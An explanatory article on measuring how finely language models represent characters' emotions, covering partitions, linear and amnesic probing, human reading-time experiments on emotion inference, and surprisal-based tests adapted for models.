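# Inferring how finely a language model represents distinctions from its outputs

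## What does it mean for a language model to represent emotions finely or coarsely?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. After training on enormous amounts of writing, it can continue a story, answer questions about it and, often, name what the people in it feel. It is harder to establish how much detail about those feelings the model keeps while it processes the text. It may distinguish many emotions, or little more than whether things are going well or badly for the people concerned, and either kind of model can produce text that sounds perceptive. The number of distinctions a representation keeps within a domain such as emotion is called its granularity, which is coarse when there are few distinctions and fine when there are many.

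In a short story that psychologists wrote for experiments on human readers, Tom takes money from the shop where his best friend works and later learns that the shop has fired the friend. The story doesn't name Tom's feeling, but most people would say he feels guilty. A model that has processed the story may represent guilt specifically, or only that something bad has happened. In the second case, its representation would fit fear or disgust as well as it fits guilt.

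Some texts support only the coarse reading. Diergarten and Nieding (2016) give the example "Peter is smiling", from which a reader can infer little more than that Peter feels something pleasant. A model that represented only "pleasant" would therefore have lost nothing. Tom's story is useful because it implies a specific emotion without stating it.

### Granularity as a partition

Formally, a representation sorts a set of situations, such as a few thousand short stories, into cells. Two stories are in the same cell exactly when the representation does not distinguish between them. Because every story is in exactly one cell, the cells form a partition. One partition is finer than another if each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other. Merging cells of the finer partition can therefore produce the coarser one, but merging cells of the coarser partition cannot produce the finer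 one.

The usual coarse way to divide emotions is by valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion or situation is. Emotion families are finer than valence but coarser than specific emotions such as guilt. Each family groups related emotions, such as those named by the various words for anger. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) points out that psychology already has the term "emotional granularity" for a person's ability to distinguish similar emotional states.

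*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a widely used data set, sorts emotions at three levels of detail. Raters labeled 58,009 English Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". The paper also merges these 28 labels into seven groups (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, neutral) and into four (positive, negative, ambiguous, neutral). "Joy" covers all the positive emotions and "surprise" all the ambiguous ones, so going from four groups to seven splits only the negative group. Guilt has no label of its own. The closest is "remorse", defined as regret or a guilty feeling, while "embarrassment" covers shame.

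| Feeling | Among 28 labels | Among 7 groups | Among 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | remorse | sadness | negative |
| Shame | embarrassment | sadness | negative |
| Fear | fear | fear | negative |
| Worry | nervousness | fear | negative |
| Anger | anger | anger | negative |
| Pride | pride | joy | positive |

A model can tell guilt from pride by valence alone, but it needs at least the seven groups to tell guilt from fear, and the level of 28 to tell guilt from shame. Evidence that a model separates guilt from fear therefore suggests that it represents something finer than valence, but leaves open whether it separates guilt from shame. Tests support a claim about fineness only down to the closest pair of emotions they compared. Granularity can also be uneven, so a model can represent anger finely but sadness and the emotions near it coarsely.

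Demszky and colleagues chose the 27 emotions over several rounds of piloting. They dropped emotions such as boredom, doubt and calmness because raters rarely chose them or could not agree on them. They added remorse after raters suggested missing emotions and the researchers looked through the comments themselves. Without remorse, the data set would have had no category that fit Tom. Someone could always divide the emotions further, for example by separating guilt over the theft from guilt over the friend's job, so "fine" means fine relative to a list of distinctions that somebody has chosen.

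Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, write the merging of cells as a formula. If E(x) is the emotion label of a text x and V(x) its valence, the usual practice assumes a fixed function f such that

E(x) = e ⟹ V(x) = f(e).

Knowing the emotion is then enough to know the valence, so merging fine labels into coarse ones can remove errors. A classifier that answers "anger" where the raters said "disgust" is wrong on the fine labels but right on the coarse ones, because f maps both to "negative". Part of the improvement in scores on coarse labels comes from this merging, so better scores alone do not show that the underlying representation is coarse.

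The formula also works poorly for mixed feelings. Öhman and Mohammad give the example of somebody who is furious about a delay but thrilled to have made it home. The label "anger" applies, yet the text as a whole may be positive. About 17 per cent of the GoEmotions comments carry more than one label. Tom, too, may well feel guilt together with shame and some fear of discovery. One repair is to treat each combination of emotions as a separate cell, which is close to Öhman and Mohammad's advice to map whole configurations of labels, instead of single labels, onto valence. This preserves the partition but creates many more cells, most of them with few examples.

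### Distance instead of cells

Another tradition in psychology places emotions along continuous dimensions instead of dividing them into cells. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, describe its most common version, a plane whose two dimensions are valence and arousal. Arousal is the degree of physiological activation or intensity, from calm to excited. Each emotion is a point in the plane. The coordinates can come from human ratings, as in the database ANEW, for which participants rated individual words for valence and arousal. Recent work tends to find that the points form a V shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to come with high arousal.

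In such a space, a finer representation can distinguish emotions that lie closer together. A representation can be coarse in two ways. It may fail to distinguish positions along a dimension, so that mild unease and terror are represented by the same point, or it may lack a dimension altogether. For example, fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, so valence and arousal alone place them close together, however precisely the two are measured. Some schemes separate them by adding dominance, which is roughly how much in control a person feels.

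Drawing borders through the space turns it into a partition, but two situations on opposite sides of a border may be closer together than two in the same cell. A test that scores only the cell therefore counts a near miss the same as any other mistake.

### What a model computes and what a researcher can measure

Suppose somebody gives a model Tom's story and then the opening of one more sentence, "It would be weeks before Tom's". Diergarten and Nieding quote how the psychologists' version went on: "guilt would subside". The model assigns a probability to that word and to every alternative. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a longer word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each in the context of the ones before it.)

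Researchers usually convert the probability into surprisal, its negative logarithm:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context).

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose the model gives "guilt" a probability of 1/4, "fear" 1/32 and "pride" 1/1024. The surprisals are then 2, 5 and 10 bits. A difference of one bit means one word is twice as probable as the other, so "guilt" is eight times as probable as "fear". If the model had kept only the valence of the story, the story could still make "pride" less probable relative to the other two, but it could not favour "guilt" over "fear". Any gap between those two would have to come from something else, such as one word being more common than the other.

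A language model processes text through a stack of layers before it produces probabilities. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text. Gemma-2-9B, a Google DeepMind model that Choi and Weber study, has 42 layers, so it computes 42 hidden states at every position.

Researchers can look for these distinctions in a model's outputs or in its hidden states. An output-based probe uses only the model's text or its word probabilities. It can compare the surprisal of "guilt" with that of "fear", or ask the model what Tom feels and record the answer. A linear probe uses the hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states for many texts whose emotions people have labelled, then trains a simple classifier on them. For each emotion, the classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products,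 then predicts the emotion with the highest sum. Training the classifier doesn't change the language model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, such classifiers flourished in 2016–2019, when researchers used them to test whether properties such as sentence length or syntactic category could be extracted from a layer.

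### Three senses of "represents"

The definition of a partition did not specify when a representation treats two situations alike. The criterion cannot be identical hidden states, because even changing Tom's name to Tim changes them. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) notes that, under the mild assumption that inputs and their representations correspond one to one, everything that can be extracted from a text can also be extracted from the model's representation of it. By that standard, every model has the finest possible partition and there is nothing to investigate. A useful criterion must specify who or what draws the distinction, and the literature contains at least three answers.

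**The information can be decoded.** On this reading a model represents Tom's guilt if somebody can recover it from the hidden states, usually with a linear probe. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, spells out the underlying notion with information theory. Entropy, H, is the average surprise at the value of a variable, and the mutual information of two variables is the amount by which knowing one lowers the entropy of the other:

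I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose a collection of stories is divided equally among guilt, fear, pride and relief, so the entropy of the emotion E is 2 bits. A hidden state R that distinguishes all four emotions carries 2 bits of information about E. A hidden state that keeps only the valence V, whether the emotion is good or bad, narrows four possibilities to two and so carries 1 bit. Both meet Yetman's condition for carrying information, which is that the mutual information I(R, E) be greater than zero. A hidden state can therefore carry information about guilt even if it records only that the emotion is bad. Granularity depends on how much R adds about E for somebody who already knows V, which is the conditional mutual information I(R, E | V). This is 0 bits for the coarse hidden state and 1 bit for the fine one.

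It is also easy to read too much into a successful linear probe. Researchers have taken success to mean that the representation is good, that the information is readable, or that it is extractable, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that it is not obvious which of these follows. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of correlated features. Many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a classifier for grammatical category may be relying on the identity of the word. Similarly, a linear probe for guilt could be detecting talk of stealing.

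**The information organises the geometry.** Shen and colleagues also argue that a high decoding score shows only that information is available, not how much it shapes the representation. For example, the hidden states for pleasant and unpleasant stories might lie ten units apart, while within the unpleasant ones guilt and fear lie a tenth of a unit apart in another direction, with very little scatter. A linear probe could separate guilt from fear perfectly, but grouping the hidden states by distance, without labels, would find only two groups, pleasant and unpleasant. Iyer and colleagues therefore measure decodability and geometry separately, alongside the emotions that the models name in their outputs.

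Shen and colleagues propose another way to measure how far a feature shapes the hidden states. They predict hidden states from a list of known features, the reverse of a linear probe, which predicts labels from hidden states. They then leave one feature out and measure how much the prediction error grows. If E(g) is the error with all features and E(gᵢ) the error without feature i, the difference E(gᵢ) − E(g) is what feature i contributes beyond the others. Applied to emotion, the list would contain valence and the specific labels, and the test would measure how much the error grows without the specific labels.

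**The information is in use.** The model represents Tom's guilt only if the information that he feels guilty, and not just that he feels something unpleasant, affects what the model does. Yetman illustrates the point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it, but it represents the streets and not the ink, because a walker uses the information about the streets. His definition has four conditions: the internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He holds that the four together are sufficient and takes no position on whether all are necessary. "Robust" means insensitive to minor changes in the surroundings, so a model whose preference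 for "guilt" vanished when the shop became a petrol station would not meet the third condition.

The information that can be decoded from a model can differ from the information the model uses, so *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) treats what is present and what is used as separate questions. Answering the second takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, one of the methods that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) discusses, researchers remove from the hidden states the information that a probe has identified, then measure whether the model's behaviour changes. If they deleted whatever separates guilt from fear and the model continued Tom's story exactly as before, the distinction would be present but unused, at least for that story.

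### Outputs, and emotions of one's own

Use is the only one of these senses that can be detected in a model's outputs. Measuring the others requires access to hidden states, and therefore a model whose parameters can be downloaded. Iyer and colleagues chose seven such models, with roughly one to nine billion parameters each, because their analysis needed the hidden states. Companies that keep their models closed sell access to the text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely words, but not to the hidden states. An outsider who wants to know how finely a closed model represents emotions can therefore use only output-based probes.

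Whether a model represents emotions finely is a separate question from whether it feels anything. The emotion in the story is Tom's, and even human readers can recognise a feeling without adopting it. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* illustrates this difference with two readers' responses to a sad character, where one feels sympathy and the other feels sad. A third reader might work out that Tom feels guilty and think he deserves to. Yetman's definition doesn't even require representations to be conscious, and his standard examples include feature detectors and cognitive maps that operate below awareness. A model could therefore separate guilt from shame in every story about Tom, and meet all four of Yetman's conditions, without having an emotion.

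## Do human readers infer specific emotions, and how was this tested?

Psychologists asked how finely readers represent the emotions of story characters long before anyone asked this about language models. They couldn't observe these representations directly, so they measured reading times. In a self-paced reading experiment, a participant reads a story on a screen a sentence or two at a time, pressing a button to move on, while a computer records how long each part takes. Researchers assume that people read a sentence faster when it agrees with their picture of the situation than when it conflicts with it.

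The interest in emotions came out of a wider dispute about how much people infer as they read. Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo (2007), in *Emotion inferences during reading comprehension*, describe two sides. Constructionists hold that readers look for a meaning that makes the whole text coherent, so they infer how characters feel about events as they unfold. Minimalists hold that readers without a special goal infer only what they need to connect neighbouring sentences, or what comes to mind easily. On the minimalist view, as Gygax and colleagues understand it, someone could finish Tom's story with no idea of his guilt and work it out only when asked. Psychologists call inferences made during reading on-line and those made afterwards off-line.

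### Opposite emotions and emotions of the same valence

Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson published the founding experiments in 1992, and Gernsbacher, Hallada and Robertson reviewed them in *How Automatically Do Readers Infer Fictional Characters' Emotional States?* (1998). The experiments used 24 stories that each implied an emotion without naming it, including Tom's, mixed with 24 filler stories. A target sentence followed each emotional story and contained an emotion word that either matched the story, as "guilt" matched Tom's, or didn't. Nearly all the later work uses a variation of this match/mismatch test.

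In the first experiment, the researchers paired emotions that were alike in intensity, duration and relevance to the self but opposite in valence, such as guilty and proud, bored and curious, or sad and joyful. Participants took longer to read sentences whose emotion word did not match the story. Each word matched one story and mismatched another, so a word's length or rarity alone could not explain the delay. But the difference in valence would be enough to produce it.

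The second experiment dealt with this by using wrong words of the same valence. After a story about boredom, for example, the target sentence might mention anger. Participants still slowed down, but less than they had for opposites. In a third experiment, participants pronounced a word aloud instead of reading a target sentence, and they were slower when the word did not match the story. Gernsbacher and her co-authors concluded that readers represent specific emotions as a normal part of understanding a story.

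Only the second experiment bears on granularity. It rules out a representation of valence alone, but how much more it shows depends on the word pairs. Boredom and anger differ in arousal, so a reader who tracked only valence and arousal could tell them apart without representing either specific emotion. Gillioz and Gygax, in *The specificity of emotion inferences as a function of emotional contextual support*, give "shy" as an example of a same-valence mismatch for "guilty". Shyness has almost nothing to do with stealing from a shop, so noticing the mismatch requires a finer distinction than valence, but a much coarser one than telling guilt from shame does.

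Other researchers also used the test. *Assessing the automaticity of moral processing* adapts it to moral information in stories, and explains the original with a story about a woman who visits a nursing home and learns that a resident has died. A reader who has already inferred her sadness should read a sentence about "this much sadness" faster than one about "this much joy". *Effects of Valence and Emotional Intensity on the Comprehension and Memorization of Texts* adds that readers who had formed no representation of the character's emotion should show no difference between the two sentences. This second prediction was challenged in 2007, after a first challenge, in 2003, to the claim that the inferred emotions are specific.

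### Several words that fit the same story

In *Emotion in Text Comprehension*, Gygax, Oakhill and Garnham (2003) first used an off-line task to ask participants which emotions were consistent with each of the 1992 stories. Participants accepted several emotions for the same story. The researchers then ran a reading-time experiment in which the target sentence contained the original word (such as "sad"), a synonym ("depressed"), a similar emotion that was not a synonym ("useless"), or a mismatching emotion ("happy"). Participants read the sentence more slowly with the mismatching word, as in 1992, but equally fast with the other three. The researchers concluded that a story evokes a general emotional response that is perhaps more informative than valence but too broad to identify one emotion.

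The comparison words from the 1992 and 2003 experiments form a graded set. The table shows this set for a story like Tom's, using the words Gillioz and Gygax give for guilt. The results in the last column are averages over many stories.

| Word in the target sentence | Relation to the implied emotion, guilt | Reading time against the original word |
|---|---|---|
| proud | opposite valence | slower |
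| shy | same valence, dissimilar emotion | slower, but by less than for opposites |
| upset | similar emotion | no difference found |
| ashamed | synonym | no difference found |

The two sets of results do not contradict each other. Readers separated guilt from shyness, but the experiments found no sign that they separated it from shame. Whether that counts as inferring a specific emotion depends on how fine a distinction "specific" requires. Treating "ashamed" as a synonym of "guilty" is itself a decision about granularity, since a scheme such as GoEmotions would label the two differently. The comparisons also don't follow emotion families neatly. "Useless" is a judgement a sad man makes about himself, and isn't really a sadness word. A complete series would go from opposite valence to another family of the same valence, then to a different emotion within the family, and then to synonyms.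 These experiments sampled the two ends of that series more clearly than the middle.

The equal reading times could reflect either a coarse representation of a single bad feeling or a fine representation of a mixed one. The experiment used the three fitting words because participants had judged that they fitted. If Tom's feelings are mixed, a reader who represented guilt, shame and upset separately would also read all three words quickly.

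### What readers choose and what slows them down

A follow-up, *Understanding Emotions in Text* (Gygax, Garnham and Oakhill, 2004), made it harder to say that the words fitted equally well. It changed the stories in two ways that should have pushed readers towards a specific emotion. One set of stories was twice as long as before, giving more information about the character's feelings. Another set contained a break in coherence, where the story made sense only if the reader inferred what the main character felt.

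The researchers tested each set with two tasks. In the forced-choice task, participants saw the original word, the synonym, the similar emotion and the mismatch, and picked the one that best described the character. They tended to pick the original word. Other participants read the same stories at their own pace, with one of the four words in the target sentence. These readers again slowed down for the mismatch and showed no difference among the other three words, both in the longer stories and in the ambiguous ones.

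People can tell which word is best, but their reading times don't reflect it. Gygax and his co-authors took this to mean that readers infer a specific emotion only when a task forces them to, and the results are consistent with that. Participants who see four words side by side can go back over the story and work out the answer then, so a correct choice is weak evidence that they inferred the emotion while reading.

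But the two tasks also differ in how they treat small differences. Someone who finds "guilty" only slightly better than "ashamed" will still choose it nearly every time, because a forced choice doesn't record the size of the preference. In a reading-time experiment, each participant sees only one of the words after a given story, and ordinary variation in reading speed can hide the slight advantage of "guilty". A weak but real preference could therefore explain why forced choice gave a clear result and reading times showed nothing. The 2004 experiments do not settle which of these explanations is right.

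### Inference or easy integration

Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo questioned in 2007 whether slower reading of a mismatching word shows that readers have inferred something about the character's emotion, as the studies described so far had all assumed. A sentence may be read quickly because the reader has already inferred what it describes, or because nothing in the story conflicts with it, which they call context integration. After "The weather is nice", a reader may already have inferred that the sun is shining. Hardly anyone will have inferred "I take the train", yet that sentence is also easy to read. Gillioz, Gygax and Tapiero, in *Individual differences and emotional inferences during reading comprehension*, point out that after the same opening people should read "John is taking the train" faster than "It is very dark", although they had inferred nothing about trains. A match/mismatch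 difference can therefore arise without any inference about the matching content.

The general worry was not new. Gernsbacher and Robertson (1992), in *Knowledge Activation Versus Sentence Mapping when Representing Fictional Characters' Emotional States*, had already looked at what activating knowledge and mapping sentences each contribute to readers' representations of emotion. What the 2007 experiment added was a control condition that measures how large a difference integration produces by itself. Call the extra time for a mismatching sentence the mismatch cost:

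cost = reading time (mismatching) − reading time (matching).

If readers infer the character's emotion, the cost for emotion words should be larger than the cost for sentences whose content nobody would have inferred:

cost(emotion) > cost(neutral).

Twenty-four students at the University of Fribourg each read 48 stories, half of which implied an emotion. Gygax and Tapiero had earlier asked thirty students for stories about particular emotions and built these 24 stories from the most common elements. In one, Suzanne walks home slowly from a nursing home, close to tears at the thought of her grandmother alone in her room. The last sentence came in four versions. Two named an emotion, saying that Suzanne felt sad or happy, and two described behaviour, saying that she sat wrapped in a blanket or danced all night. Each participant read one version of each story, and so read six stories with each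 kind of ending.

The neutral sentences came from twelve of the filler stories. In these stories the target was the second sentence, so participants had only one sentence to infer from. In one, Jean is preparing for a conference in the East, and the next sentence says that he wants to make the most of the trip. In another, Cindy is on her way to the gym, and the next sentence says that she finds gyms individualistic and prefers volleyball, which a knee injury explains later. In a pilot study, twenty people rated such pairs from 1 (an impossible continuation) to 7 (an obvious one). The matching sentences averaged 4.28, close to the rating for "possible", and the mismatching ones averaged 1.55.

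Longer sentences take longer to read regardless of content, so the researchers first estimated how each participant's reading time depended on the number of characters. They then analysed how far each actual time was from the estimate. A mismatch slowed reading more for sentences describing behaviour than for sentences with emotion words (F(1, 23) = 8.68, p < .01) or neutral sentences (F(1, 23) = 11.65, p < .01). F compares the difference between two slowdowns with how much that difference varies across participants. The researchers found no such difference between sentences with emotion words and neutral sentences. Participants were slower to read that Suzanne was happy than that she was sad, but a mismatch in a neutral sentence slowed them by about as much.

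Readers in the earlier experiments may therefore have slowed down only because "happy" is hard to fit into a story about a sad visit, so the slowing alone does not show that they had inferred an emotion.

### A component that several emotions share

Gygax and colleagues treat an emotion as having several parts, including its valence, the person's evaluation of the situation, the state of the body and behaviour. They proposed that readers usually infer only some of these parts, and that behaviour, such as clenching a fist after a frustration or freezing in a frightening situation, is easy to infer. Inferring more parts would eventually lead to a specific emotion, but an ordinary reader of an ordinary story may never infer enough of them.

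This would explain the equal reading times found in 2003. In one of the stories, a man loses his job, has a car accident and finds out that his wife wants a divorce. A reader who pictures him crying, or with lowered shoulders, can connect that picture equally well to "depressed", "miserable" or "useless". Such a representation would also be easy to revise when the plot turns. People cry from joy as well as grief, so sorting situations by behaviour can group some that valence would separate, which means the representation isn't just a coarser list of emotions. A reader might have quite a detailed idea of what Suzanne does but only a vague idea of what she feels.

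Mismatching sentences slowed readers more when they described behaviour than when they named an emotion. This is a positive finding and the best evidence for this account. Gygax and colleagues caution that reading times can't distinguish an inference readers made earlier from one they make on meeting the target sentence, so the result doesn't show that readers had already inferred a detail such as the blanket. They also consider whether behaviour sentences are simply easier to integrate, but argue that this might explain only why people read the matching ones quickly, not why they read the mismatching ones so slowly. That argument isn't decisive, because dancing all night may contradict a sad story more vividly than the word "happy" does, and a stronger contradiction would slow readers more whatever they had inferred.

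The comparison between emotion words and neutral sentences provides weaker evidence because it is a null result from 24 readers. The researchers give F values for the two comparisons with behaviour but none for this one, so readers of the paper can't tell how close it came to significance. With six sentences of each kind per participant, the study could have missed an extra difficulty with emotion words. The conditions also differ in other ways. Suzanne's story stays the same while its ending changes, whereas the matching and mismatching neutral sentences belong to different stories and come earlier in them. When the researchers repeated the analysis across stories instead of participants, they counted the same twelve neutral stories again for each of the four lists of materials, which makes that analysis seem to have more items than it did.

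The 1992 experiments still don't support the older interpretation. A mismatch cost is evidence of an inference only if it exceeds the cost of a mere misfit, and those experiments had no control for this. But the absence of an extra cost in this experiment doesn't show that readers do not infer emotions. Gygax and colleagues mostly avoid that conclusion, and say that emotion words *might* not be part of readers' representations. In a footnote, they report preliminary results from another experiment, where the cost for emotion words seemed to grow when participants had more time between sentences, while the cost for behaviour shrank. If this holds up, readers do infer the emotion, but later.

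### How much the story and the reader supply

The stories may never have contained enough information to identify one emotion. Diergarten and Nieding cite Molinari and colleagues (2009) as finding that how specific an emotion readers infer depends on how much background information they have. They summarize the field as showing that readers don't distinguish very similar terms, such as "depressed" and "miserable", but do distinguish less similar emotions of the same valence. Doubling the length of the stories in 2004 didn't help, which seems to be evidence against the importance of background. Gillioz and Gygax reply, in effect, that what matters is which information a story adds.

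The 24 stories were based on GRID, a psychological questionnaire that lists 144 features of emotional episodes and records how strongly people associate each with a given emotion. The features belong to five components: how the person evaluates the situation, facial and vocal expression, bodily changes, what the person is inclined to do, and the subjective feeling. The full version of each story had one sentence per component, describing the feature most typical of the emotion. The happiness story, for example, included a smile, a faster heartbeat and a situation that was pleasant in itself. In the weaker version, neutral sentences replaced those about expression and bodily changes, so that a wider range of emotion words would fit.

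Only the story before the target sentence changed. This is better than comparing "sad" with "depressed", because differences between two words can't affect the result. Gillioz and Gygax predicted that a fuller story would produce a more specific representation, so participants would read the emotion word faster. Instead, participants read the target sentence faster after the weaker story.

The researchers ran two further tasks, one asking participants whether the sentences made sense and the other testing their memory. They concluded from the first that difficulty in fitting the sentence to the story did not cause the slowing, and found some evidence in the second that the slowing reflects integration. They suggest that readers can build a specific emotion into their representation, but only with the right support from the story. That may be correct, but it changes how reading time is interpreted.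 In every earlier experiment, faster reading meant a closer match to what the reader had in mind, whereas here the better match took longer to read and the researchers count the extra time as a sign of richer processing. If a close match can speed reading in one design and slow it in another, reading time alone can't rank words by how close they are to the reader's representation.

Readers also differ in how they represent a character's emotion. Gillioz, Gygax and Tapiero tested 86 students on the stories that Gygax and Tapiero had built, and excluded three for extremely long reading times. Participants first read normally, then tried to put themselves in the character's place. The researchers had reasoned that people with more working memory or more empathy might combine enough components to infer a specific emotion when others would not. Mismatches again slowed reading more for behaviour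 than for emotion words, which supports the 2007 finding with more than three times as many readers. The gap was widest when participants with a good memory for visual and spatial information imagined themselves in the story. For these participants, the instruction to imagine thus strengthened the behavioural part of what they represented, relative to the emotion word. Averaging results over participants and ways of reading can hide such differences.

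### Faces in place of words

Another way to avoid having to fit a word into a story is to test readers after the story ends. In *Affective theory of mind inferences contextually influence the recognition of emotional facial expressions*, Stewart, Schepman and colleagues had 32 people read four-sentence stories that implied anger or fear without using any emotion words. In one story, Lucy researches a big report for a local newspaper, partly at her own expense, and finds it on the front page under her editor's name. After each story, participants saw a photograph of an angry or fearful face and pressed a key to identify the emotion. The face was unrelated to the story, and the researchers did not ask participants what Lucy felt.

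Participants recognised angry faces faster after angry stories than after fearful ones (p = .002), and fearful faces faster after fearful stories (p < .001). Anger and fear are close together on both valence and arousal, so these dimensions can't easily account for the result, as they could for boredom and anger. The story also affected speed in a second experiment, which used happy and sad stories and faces. In the experiment with anger and fear, the story affected accuracy as well.

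This is better evidence than the same-valence experiment of 1992 that readers infer something finer than valence. Context integration of the 2007 kind is also a less natural explanation here, because the face does not continue the story. It is still possible, however, because the two possible answers, such as "Angry" and "Fearful", appeared on the screen beside the face. A participant who had just read about Lucy may have found the word "Angry" more fitting and pressed its key faster, and may have made the connection only on seeing the word. The experiment also compared only two emotions, from different families, so it does not show whether Tom's story would speed up recognition of a guilty face more than an ashamed one, if people could tell such faces apart at all.

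Whether readers appeared to infer specific emotions depended on the words and the task. When the alternative was pride, readers needed only valence to make the distinction. When it was shyness, or fear after a story about anger, they distinguished emotions more finely than by valence. When it was shame, their reading times showed no distinction, although they tended to prefer one word when they had to choose. The 1992 and 2003 experiments used the same stories but followed them with different words, so their results can differ without any difference in how finely the two groups of readers represented emotions. A claim about how finely readers represent emotions should therefore specify both the task and the closest pair of emotions.

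## How is a reading-time experiment turned into a test of a language model?

Researchers measure a language model's surprisal at a word instead of reading time, because a standard model does the same amount of computation whether or not the word fits the story. Unexpected words have higher surprisal, and people read them more slowly. The stories, target sentences and comparison words can stay much as the psychologists wrote them.

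*Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2024) tested people and language models on the same 21 stories about everyday activities. In one story, Anne bakes a cake and adds star-shaped sprinkles. In one version she has already got out the cake decorations, in another she has found that she has none, and the third doesn't mention decorations. First, 251 people read three stories each at their own pace. The researchers then gave the texts to language models and averaged the surprisal of the words about the sprinkles. Those words were the same in all three versions, so any difference in surprisal had to come from the earlier text.

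### The procedure

Applied to Tom's story, the test has four steps:

1. Give the model the story and the opening of a target sentence, such as "When Tom next saw his friend, he felt".
2. Read off the probability of "guilty" as the next word and convert it to surprisal.
3. Add "guilty" to the text and read off the surprisal of each remaining word in the sentence.
4. Start again from the same story and opening with each comparison word: "ashamed", "upset", "shy" and "proud".

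A person can read a story for the first time only once, so psychologists have to test different words on different people. Nothing carries over between a model's runs, so a researcher can test every word after every story. The researcher needs the probability of each word, however small, and an interface that lists only the few most likely words will often leave out "shy".

The third step comes from how people read. Arehalli and Linzen (2024) explain in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* that a long reading time can reflect difficulty with the word on the screen or with one just before it. *Text difficulty modulates the surprisal effect in self-paced reading* compared four kinds of language model and found both effects with each, at similar sizes.

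The surprisal of a later word measures how well that word fits once the emotion word is in place, not a delayed reaction to the emotion word. For example, "about the money" is easier to predict after "he felt guilty" than after "he felt proud". The summed surprisal of all the words in the sentence is the closest counterpart to the sentence reading times of the 1992 and 2003 experiments. But this total combines how strongly the model expected "guilty" with how well the rest of the sentence follows from it, so it is better to report the two separately.

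### Correcting for how common a word is

Some emotion words are much more common than others, and a model gives common words higher probabilities whatever the story. This can make a comparison between two words misleading. Suppose that after Tom's story a model gives "guilty" and "upset" the same probability, 0.020. Both words then have a surprisal of 5.6 bits, a difference of zero, so the model seems not to distinguish guilt from being upset.

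Now suppose the researcher removes the story and gives the model only the opening of the target sentence. "Guilty" has a probability of 0.0005 and "upset" 0.004. The story has therefore made "guilty" 40 times as probable as before and "upset" only 5 times. In bits, the gain from the story is

gain(w) = surprisal(w without the story) − surprisal(w after the story) = log₂ [P(w | story) / P(w | no story)],

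which is 5.3 bits for "guilty" and 2.3 bits for "upset". Information theorists call this quantity pointwise mutual information.

Raw surprisal measures how improbable a word is after the story, while the gain measures how much the story raised that word's probability. A model may give "upset" the highest probability even though the story raised the probability of "guilty" by a larger factor. The gain is usually more useful for inferring granularity. If the story affected the next word only by being unpleasant, it would multiply the probability of every purely unpleasant emotion word by the same factor, and "guilty" and "upset" would gain equally. A gap of three bits between their gains therefore needs some other explanation.

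Gains can be misleading for rare words. If "remorseful" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, it gains 6.6 bits, more than "guilty", although the model will still almost never use it. Small errors in such a low starting probability also change the gain a lot. A researcher should therefore report the probabilities as well.

Removing the story also removes everything else in it. Any story about a troubled friendship probably makes a model expect feelings of some kind, so part of each gain has nothing to do with guilt. A better baseline is another story. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) does this with verbs, subtracting the surprisal of a verb in a plausible context from the surprisal of the same verb in an implausible one. The same subtraction with two emotions needs a guilt story G and a fear story F:

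contrast = [S(guilty | F) − S(guilty | G)] + [S(afraid | G) − S(afraid | F)].

S is surprisal. Each word's overall frequency cancels within its bracket, and any tendency of one story to make all emotion words more probable cancels between the brackets. Both stories are unpleasant, so a model that tracks only valence should give a contrast near zero. The same design could test whether a model distinguishes guilt from shame, but only with a guilt story that "ashamed" fits badly and a shame story that "guilty" fits badly. The published stories are not much help here, since people accepted several emotions for each.

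### What each pattern would suggest

The graded comparison words can produce several patterns. The table gives the main ones for Tom's story, using gains instead of raw surprisal.

| Pattern of gains | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| All five words gain about equally | The story's emotion does not affect the choice of word | The target sentence does not call for an emotion word |
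| "Proud" gains least and the other four gain equally | The model uses valence and nothing finer | Too few stories to detect smaller differences |
| "Guilty", "ashamed" and "upset" gain equally, and more than "shy" | A distinction finer than valence, as in the human reading times | The model represents several feelings separately, and all of them fit Tom |
| "Guilty" gains more than "ashamed" and "upset" | The model separates guilt from its close neighbours | The model has memorised the story, or associates "guilty" with theft |

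In this story, a model could favour "guilty" without representing anything about Tom's feelings, because the word is also a verdict and often appears near words about stealing in news and court reports. The opening "he felt" makes the legal sense unlikely, but the association could still affect the model's prediction. A story in which somebody feels guilty about forgetting a birthday would avoid this problem.

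The stories must also not contain any of the words being compared. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave language models short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The ending doesn't make sense, since she hasn't eaten an apple before. Yet in every model tested, "apple" had a lower surprisal than in a version whose earlier sentences mentioned only pears. A story saying that Tom was *not* afraid could therefore make "afraid" more probable.

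### How well surprisal matches human reading

A researcher who compares a model's pattern with the human results has to assume that surprisal and reading difficulty rise together, as they do in ordinary text. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* describes processing time as growing roughly in proportion to surprisal across many data sets. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* estimates that reading time increases by about 2.1 per cent for each standard deviation of surprisal, and finds a smaller effect when readers do a second task at the same time.

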